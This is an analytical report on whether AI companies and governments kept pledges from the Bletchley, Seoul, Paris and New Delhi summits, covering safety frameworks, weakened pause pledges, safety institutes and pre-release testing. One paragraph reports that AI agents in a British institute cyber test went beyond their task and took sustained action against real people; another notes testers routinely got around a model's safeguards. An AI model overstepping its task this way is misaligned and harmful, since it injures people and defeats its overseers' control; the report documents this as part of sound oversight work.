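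But 13 of the 16 signatories had no framework when they signed in Seoul. By METR's count in December 2025, seven of them had since published one. More than half of all the frameworks then in existence dated from 2025, the year of the Paris deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Amazon, one of the seven, describes its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. The summit's deadline is the simplest explanation for so many frameworks appearing around the same time, though some of these companies might have written one anyway, perhaps to prepare for European rules on general-purpose models.

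Summits had also influenced some earlier company policies. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta described their approaches to capability scaling in October 2023 because Britain asked them to do so before the Bletchley summit.

The Seoul summit probably changed little at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, apart from committing them to publicly explain any later changes. It probably did get a new promise from companies such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and G42, but the promise was to write their own rules, which must have made signing much easier. The Chinese pledge of December 2024 reuses much of the Seoul text but omits its emphasis on red lines, which suggests that even this promise imposed some burden.

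Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany it. California has since passed such a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework much like the Seoul one.

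## Did the companies keep their Seoul pledges?

The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Most of the 16 original signatories published something around then, but much of it was vague. Four of the leading companies have since weakened the most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model they could not make safe enough.

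### Who published a framework?

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) found only four published frameworks in September 2024. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and the same number nine months later, in December. The companies that missed the deadline seem to have come under little pressure to catch up.

The Midas Project (2025), which describes itself as a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and six got an F. This suggests that six complied in full, four complied in part and six failed. The highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something, so the Midas Project was already judging what companies published as well as whether they published.

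Later counts cover all 20 signatories. Zhang and colleagues found in November 2025 that eight had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies. Stelling and colleagues name only six without one: the three Chinese companies, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. The difference is IBM and Samsung, which METR includes as borderline cases in its online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance but has not written a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on phones and similar products.

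The delivery rate is 38% by the Midas Project's count (six of 16 companies), 60% by a broader count (12 of 20), and 70% if IBM and Samsung are also judged to have delivered. The companies that did not publish a safety framework could argue that their models lag too far behind to be covered, but Naver and Cohere are not among the leaders either, and they published theirs.

Little had changed more than a year after the deadline. Stelling and colleagues still counted twelve frameworks when they revised their study after February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026.

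### How good are the frameworks?

A company could meet the deadline with a nearly empty document. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, made the most detailed attempt to grade the content. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, which it could express, for instance, as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks.

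A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 25% if it covers the subject partly and with few details, and 50% if it covers the subject decently but with important gaps. Only an exemplary treatment scores 100%. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

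Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied its peers' best provision on every criterion.

This is probably the study's most useful number. Some other company has already published each of these stronger commitments, which makes it harder for a company to call them impractical. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model can make strong promises that demand little of it. For example, G42 is the only one of the twelve companies with a formal management committee for AI risk. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies the researchers regard as leaders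 in capability.

The scores do not measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept. The Seoul text never asked for risk management on the model of nuclear power, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that a typical company kept 18% of its word. Some criteria do come close to particular clauses, however:

- The companies promised to define the risks they would find intolerable. All twelve scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, and they typically relied on words like "severe" without saying what would count.
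- They promised to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, although most of their wording about pausing is discretionary.
- They promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". No company undertakes to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, which is a weakness but not a broken promise.

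The study acknowledges most of its limits. It assessed only the frameworks, so a company with careful but unpublished practices scores badly. It checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third, as the study discloses. Anthropic's top score is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

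### What happened to the promise to stop?

The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Outside checks of compliance remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists. But outsiders can see whether the companies' policies still include the promise.

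The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for strong action on extreme AI risks, and several of the seven experts on its grading panel share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The panel gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, using 37 indicators with no fixed weights. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. No company promised in Seoul to support such a ban. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

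The index is also not fully independent of the study by Stelling and colleagues, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution. But the finding about pause pledges depends much less on grades, because it concerns the wording of the companies' policies.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stricter safeguards once a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause when the company could not meet those requirements.

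Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition holds in a close race with even one rival that cannot show this.

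Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Thresholds turned out to be hard to measure. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, so it can't show that the risk is high either.
- Governments have moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

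An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

That argument has some force. If the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones will lead development, and the world may be no safer. But the same was true in May 2024, when Anthropic signed a promise that made no exception for rivals carrying on. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard. By its own account, Anthropic met its earlier requirements without much difficulty and rewrote the policy before it reached the harder ones.

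The measurement problem is harder to dismiss, and it affects every signatory. The Seoul commitments depend on companies being able to tell when a model has reached a threshold. If the company with the best-scoring framework often can't, the others probably can't either.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding. But Stelling and colleagues quote a loophole in that policy under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The employees seem to have promised more in conversation than the company had in writing.

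The new policy also requires more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company can with or without a policy.

#### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made a narrower change. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework still calls for halting development at the highest level of danger, but it allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to what other companies have released. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI can do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than its rivals'. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the company's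 internal safety group, so they also decide whether these conditions are met.

In its framework at the time of the Paris deadline, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that a later version, 3.0, lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Its thresholds are also less precise. One was previously set at roughly double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, but version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The company did add coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models that it uses only internally.

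Meta's earlier framework also depended on rivals, because its threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In April 2026 the company published a replacement that names the executives who decide on releases and covers the risk of losing control of a model. One of the institute's reviewers thought Meta had nevertheless backslid on pausing, and others complained that the new framework leaves some thresholds undisclosed. Meta's overall grade in the same index still rose from D to D+.

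The usual justification for such conditions comes from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Stelling and colleagues cite its argument that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But if each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one company's lower standard gives all the others an excuse to lower theirs. The joint pledge that 16 companies had just made was supposed to prevent this.

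#### Were the changes breaches?

Under the Seoul text, a company that changes its approach must publish its reasons, which Anthropic did at length. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's changes, or for those xAI made between February and August 2025. Anthropic did best on this clause, even though it made the most dramatic retreat. But the clause covers a company's approach to meeting its commitments, and it is a stretch to read it as permission to drop one.

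The institute's finding about weaker policies also doesn't show that any of the four companies acted recklessly or released a model that its old policy would have held back. The evidence about what companies did is less complete and more mixed.

xAI comes closest to the case of the invented Larkspur AI, which released a model that had passed its own threshold. The company's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. The final framework appeared a month later without them. Because the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI could argue that it never broke a rule. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, despite a commitment to share such results.

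OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to smaller lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

There is also evidence that Anthropic kept a promise even though doing so was a burden. In May 2025 it activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and it says it takes such precautions even when unsure whether a model has passed the threshold. It also says its old policy led it to develop those safeguards. This is the company's own account, but it describes a threshold working as intended.

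### Anthropic and Z.ai on the three tests

Two signatories show why published compliance figures disagree.

| Test | Anthropic | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Published a policy in September 2023, before the pledge, and has updated it many times since | Had no framework in June 2026 |
| Quality | 34% on the 65 criteria, for a policy it has since replaced; B- from the institute's panel for its framework | No score on the 65 criteria; D- from the institute's panel |
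| Conduct | Activated stricter safeguards in 2025; dropped its unilateral pause pledge in 2026 | Has no published thresholds that outsiders could check it against |

A simple count of documents gives a clear result, because Anthropic kept its promise and Z.ai did not.

The quality scores depend on how companies without a framework are treated. Stelling and colleagues left Z.ai out because it had no framework to score, so a company that published nothing could not lower the median. If the eight signatories without a full framework counted as zero, the median would fall from 18% to between 10% and 11%. The Future of Life Institute graded Z.ai on its safety framework even though the company has none. Reviewers gave it some credit for signing general commitments and having a dedicated safety team. Overall, Z.ai came fifth of the nine companies, ahead of xAI, which has a framework.

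A list of companies that have weakened their pause pledges includes Anthropic and leaves out Z.ai, but only because Z.ai never wrote the Seoul promise into a policy of its own. Companies therefore have a reason to stay vague, since breaking a specific promise attracts more criticism than never making the promise specific.

Chinese rules require companies such as Z.ai to register public-facing models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, according to Zhang and colleagues. Those rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, whereas the Seoul pledge was about catastrophic risks. Z.ai relies on government guidance for its long-term safety strategy, which one of the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". However, it answered the institute's questionnaire, unlike four of the nine companies, and the institute credits it with some provision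 for responding to incidents.

### Why OpenAI scores 83% in one study and 33% in another

Wang and colleagues had already graded 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI scored only 33% on its safety framework, but the two scores measure different things, so they don't show that it kept its White House promises better than its Seoul ones.

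Wang and colleagues gave a company one point or none on each of 30 indicators. A company that published a short but adequate account of having outsiders attack its models would get the full point, whereas Stelling and colleagues might give a similarly short passage 25%. Their standard was also more demanding because it came from aviation and nuclear power, while Wang and colleagues asked only whether a company had shown that it did what it had promised.

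Wang and colleagues accepted anything a company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, including research papers and product policies, while Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. Wang and colleagues also included companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, such as Apple and Adobe, and gave low scores to companies that published little rather than leaving them out.

Companies seem more willing to describe their security plans than to publish evidence that they have carried them out. Wang and colleagues found that companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Stelling and colleagues, however, found that some of the companies' most precise commitments were about security. A company that copied the best provisions from its peers would score 74% on containing its models, but only 40% on safeguards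 against misuse. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a company's defences would help an attacker, but it means that outsiders mostly have to take this part of the pledge on trust.

### From pledge to law

While some companies were loosening their own policies, lawmakers were making parts of the pledge compulsory. The EU's AI Act sets binding obligations, and developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by using the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that the EU published in July 2025. New York's RAISE Act of 2025, like California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

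| Seoul promise | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give a framework to the EU's AI Office | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including one that no current model has reached | Describe the thresholds used to identify catastrophic risk |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Decide whether to go ahead according to whether the risks are acceptable | Describe how risk assessments and safeguards affect the decision to deploy |
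| Report publicly on how this works | Report serious incidents, within two days for the worst disruption of critical infrastructure | Report incidents within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Unlike the pledge, the laws carry penalties and apply to companies that never signed it. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, a small sum for the largest AI companies. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Illinois has gone further on checking compliance by requiring independent audits.

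The laws share the pledge's main weakness, which is that companies choose their own thresholds. SB 53 holds each company to what it has written, so a promise to "consider" options is much safer than a clear limit that the company can be caught breaking. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. Anthropic now uses a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It dropped the pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Liability was not among the reasons it gave, and the timing alone proves little, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed the same incentive to avoid clear limits.

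The pledge's lasting value may be as a model for these laws. Anthropic (2026) argues that the principles behind voluntary policies helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU code. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the similarities support its claim, since all three also combine a published framework, thresholds and planned safeguards. The Seoul summit's own influence is less clear, because lawmakers could have copied the idea directly from the three companies that already had it. However, it is easier to require something that many companies already do, and by March 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, most of them written for the Seoul deadline.

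The laws also make the pledge harder to evaluate, because a large developer that publishes a framework in California today may be doing so only to comply with the law.

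## Did governments deliver what they announced?

Governments have done best with promises that one of them could carry out alone. Britain organised a scientific report on AI and an institute to test models, and both are still going three years later. Governments have achieved much less when several of them had to agree on something difficult. Progress on testing models before release falls in between, because it depends on companies' willingness to hand over their models and, as became obvious in September 2026, on the White House.

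### The scientific report

Ministers at Bletchley commissioned a report on what scientists know about advanced AI and its risks, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. His team has published a version before every summit since: an interim report in May 2024, just before Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025, before Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, before New Delhi. The team also issued two shorter "key updates" in late 2025. In the second, it announced that the next full edition would appear "ahead of the AI Impact Summit", so it was openly treating the summit as a deadline.

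Governments have little control over the text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. A government can object to a sentence in the report but can't remove it, whereas any government can delay a summit declaration. Brookings found the new edition concrete about testing methods and clear that many of the tests are still immature.

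It is much less clear that governments act on the report. The press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) said its findings would inform the discussions in New Delhi, and Bengio presented them there. But negotiators had an almost final declaration within a week of the report's release, and the word "risk" does not appear in that text. The second key update had also warned that the effectiveness of companies' risk frameworks in practice remained uncertain, although the number of companies adopting them had more than doubled in 2025. Governments could have responded by asking companies for evidence that the frameworks work, but neither the New Delhi declaration nor the company pledges announced there included such a request.

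### The institutes and their new names

Britain's AI safety institute started work in November 2023, and the American one followed within months. The British institute is part of the government's technology department and has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it this power would take legislation.

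The British and American institutes started with very different funding. The British government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own. Because these allocations cover different periods, they show only roughly what each government spent. The gap between the British and American institutes seems to have lasted. Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that Bloomberg describes the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News, calls the American one "tiny".

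Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. That claim comes from the annual report of the department that runs the institute, so it is close to a self-assessment. The evidence is better for the institute's testing software, Inspect, because several other national institutes and independent evaluators have chosen to use it.

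Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and changed their purposes. In February, days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and said it would not work on bias or free speech. Its new job was narrower, but arguably closer to the subject of the Bletchley summit than its old one. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It became the industry's main point of contact in the government and kept its work on national-security testing.

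By October 2026 the American centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump has officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Who directs the centre's staff matters more than its new name. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, the AP's sources said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre also had no permanent leader, although it had appointed a director in May, and it had stopped publishing its research.

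While the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can tell whether its tests are good or whether politics has affected them. White House supervision doesn't necessarily make the tests worse, and it may give the results more weight with the officials who decide what happens to a model.

### The network

In Seoul, the leaders' group signed a statement of intent on cooperation between their institutes. The resulting network started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its membership was the same in 2026. Neither China nor India, which hosted the most recent summit, is a member.

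The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They found that small differences in method could give different scores for the same model. Later exercises covered ten languages and AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves.

The network's main product since then deals with the problem of method. In July 2026 it published its first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers four things:

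- how to decide what a test is for and choose a suitable benchmark;
- how to keep settings and scoring consistent, so that two testers' results are comparable;
- how to draw out a model's full abilities, since a lazy test makes a model look safer than it is;
- how to record results and find errors.

The guide is for independent evaluators and is not binding. It took twenty months from the network's founding and builds on existing American guidance. It is still useful, because governments would struggle to agree on which models are dangerous if their institutes measured the same model differently.

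Members also published essays on questions they have not settled. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, with its tools and users, rather than the model alone. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help an attacker. France's institute suggested that testers with little time first ask what decision the result will affect.

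The network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and that Britain will become its coordinator. NIST (2026), the account by the standards agency that houses the American centre, instead emphasises that the centre hosted the meeting, that the early consensus reflected the centre's own work, and that the centre would go on advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network. The two governments were evidently cooperating while competing for influence.

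### Which models did governments test?

At Bletchley's closed session, ten countries and the EU recognised the importance of testing new models with the companies that build them, though no company promised to provide a model. Progress was slow at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let the British institute test a model before release.

The first detailed results came late that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The testers could routinely get around Sonnet's safeguards. In the American institute's set of 40 hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. The institutes published both reports after the companies released the models, so the public could not use the findings to argue for a delay.

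The American tests relied on agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk. It announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the government can test models before and after release, and companies may, but don't have to, supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. These versions matter because a normal model may refuse to help with a cyberattack that it is capable of carrying out.

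Governments can test openly released models without the developer's permission, but only after release. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but has published no safety framework, so the institute's test gave outsiders information about the model that they could not get from a company framework.

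Testing carries its own dangers. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute deserves some credit for publishing the incident and pausing its work, as the Seoul commitments asked companies to do.

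#### The American arrangement

The United States has set up a testing arrangement that did not come from the summits. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare in October. Officials then negotiated release standards with the companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). They finished the framework, which tests how well models can hack, on 3 August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

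The White House finalized a voluntary AI testing framework but did not publish the document, the measures it uses or the date when testing would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the framework is any good.

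It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A company that needs the government's goodwill to reach its customers will find it hard to refuse a test.

This is the closest any government outside the EU has come to the early access that Sunak wanted in 2023, although the administration behind it rejects global governance of AI. In September 2026, this national arrangement conflicted with the international one.

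#### The September interruption

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico this was "Because they're American companies" and, according to Stan, said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it and that it was working with the government to widen access.

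Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House request reportedly covered these models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On the day of the launches, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the United Nations that Britain would work towards standards for the secure development of the most capable AI.

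The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer line on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the report that access had stopped and the report that it had resumed. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer.

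The Bletchley testing statement was loose enough to allow such a delay, so it is hard to say that anyone broke a summit promise. But the episode undercuts Sunak's claim at the time that governments and companies would work together on testing models before release. One member of the institutes' network had asked companies to keep models from the network's coordinator, and the companies' private agreements with Britain gave the institute no way to object.

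Britain's AI Security Institute isn't asking for legal powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's story, says the institute does not seek to "mandate requirements" and wants to develop best practice with the industry. It also argues that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. If so, a test shortly before release comes too late for some dangers, such as harm caused by a model that only the company's own staff are using. The 2023 statement did not cover that case.

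### The risk thresholds

In Seoul, ministers planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains a threshold or a proposal for one.

The OECD asked the public for views on thresholds in the summer of 2024, and officials may have exchanged proposals in private. The ministers had hedged their plan so carefully that even an unpublished paper might satisfy it. But the governments did not deliver what an ordinary reader of the plan would expect.

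The change of American administration three weeks before the Paris summit is part of the explanation, as is France's choice of other themes. The task was also harder than commissioning a report, because governments would have had to agree on questions such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much and how to measure it. Anthropic later had difficulty telling whether its own models had crossed such a line, which suggests that the scientific problem was real. The ministers also named no one to write the proposals, whereas the scientific report had a chair and a staff from the start.

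The result is that companies still largely set their own thresholds, even under the EU's code of practice.

### Paris and New Delhi: money announced, work done

France's main practical initiative was a platform for public-interest AI, which Italy had thought too vague. It launched at the summit as Current AI, with $400 million in initial commitments from the French government, foundations and companies, and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Another project, ROOST, began with $27 million to build free online-safety tools. France also founded a coalition on sustainable AI with two UN agencies.

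DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) counts the philanthropic commitments in Paris among the summits' practical deliverables. That is generous, because a commitment is only a promise of money. Accounts, or a list of grants with names and amounts, would show that the money was paid, and datasets and tools used by people outside the project would show that the work was done. The launch figures include neither kind of evidence, so they don't show whether Current AI has done what its founders hoped.

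The OECD's reporting system for AI developers, a less noticed item from Paris, has a clearer record. Launched at the summit, it lets companies report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 drew up in 2023. Companies choose whether to report and what to include. Companies and other organisations sent in reports, outside researchers assessed them, and by March 2026 the OECD was preparing a second version of the system, according to Brookings.

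The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. The General Assembly has since set up both. It confirmed the panel's members in February 2026, and the dialogue was due to open in Geneva that July. Little of this is due to the summit, since both ideas grew out of the Global Digital Compact that UN members agreed in 2024.

The sums pledged in New Delhi were far larger. techUK's *Key Outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and about $20 billion for start-ups and advanced technology, while India's government has committed about $1.2 billion to its whole national AI programme. Companies usually spread infrastructure pledges over many years and include projects they had already planned, so the total is weak evidence of what the summit caused. Other governments also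 could not hold India to it.

There was better evidence of work in the models that three Indian developers presented during the summit:

- Sarvam AI introduced two language models trained entirely in India.
- Gnani.ai launched a voice model that covers 12 Indian languages and works on slow connections.
- BharatGen presented an open-source model for Indian languages.

techUK presents these as the result of a national industrial strategy. The government had approved its programme almost two years earlier, so the summit probably gave the developers a date and an audience rather than a reason to start. In any case, this was a domestic achievement and not one that the other 85 countries had promised.

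Governments only "took note" of the declaration's own projects, such as the Trusted AI Commons and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, so no endorser has promised to fund or use them. DFRLab also points out that the declaration has no specific commitments on shared research agendas. By the Geneva summit in June 2027, however, anyone should be able to check how many testing tools the Commons contains and who has used them.

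### Nobody has the job of checking

No official body tracks whether governments keep their summit promises, because the summits have no permanent secretariat. Most of the evidence above therefore comes from the governments that made the promises or from journalists who chose to follow up.

Without a record, even careful observers credit the wrong event or institution. techUK calls the International AI Safety Report an output of the New Delhi summit, although ministers had commissioned it at Bletchley. DFRLab credits the Bletchley summit with Britain's institute, which Sunak had announced the week before. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American centre still convened the institutes' network, three months after Britain took over as coordinator. These errors are small, but a government could exploit them to claim a success or avoid blame for a failure.

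Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, promised to "track progress toward past and future commitments" from all four summits in *Building Momentum*, published the week after the New Delhi summit. It planned to discuss the commitments at the UN's AI for Good summit and the UN dialogue in 2026. It also promised regular online meetings from the spring to help experts give the Swiss hosts practical recommendations.

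The organisation has some record of following through between summits. After the Paris summit, it decided that nobody had properly defined what independent checks on AI should do, spent a year working on this with outside groups, and released a report in New Delhi. But its pledge to track commitments has the same weaknesses as the pledges it would track, since it gives no date for the first results and doesn't explain how the organisation will decide whether a promise has been kept. Its ties to the industry matter less for checking governments than for checking companies, some of which are its partners.

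A tracker would also have to separate promises that look similar in the news. The main government promises stood as follows in late 2026, judged by delivery, quality and conduct.

| Promise | Date | Delivery | Quality | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report on AI risks | Bletchley, November 2023 | Interim version and two full editions, each before a summit | More than 100 experts, with full control of the text | Little sign of it in the New Delhi Declaration |
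| British AI safety institute | October 2023 | Working, as the AI Security Institute | Published tests and widely used software, but no power to demand models | Paused its riskiest tests after an incident and reported it |
| American AI safety institute | November 2023 | Working, as CAISSI | Testing agreements with five companies | Had stopped publishing research by November 2026 |
| Government role in testing before release | Bletchley, November 2023 | Partly: some models from some companies | Voluntary; early results came out after release | The US asked companies to hold models back from Britain in September 2026, then relented |
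| Cooperation between institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | Network of ten members since November 2024 | Joint tests and one best-practice guide | Members still meet and publish together |
| Proposals on risk thresholds | Seoul, due by February 2025 | None in the Paris or New Delhi texts | Nothing public to judge | Companies set their own thresholds |
| Public-interest AI platform | Paris, February 2025 | Launched as Current AI | $400 million committed at launch | Depends on grants and tools, which the launch figures don't show |
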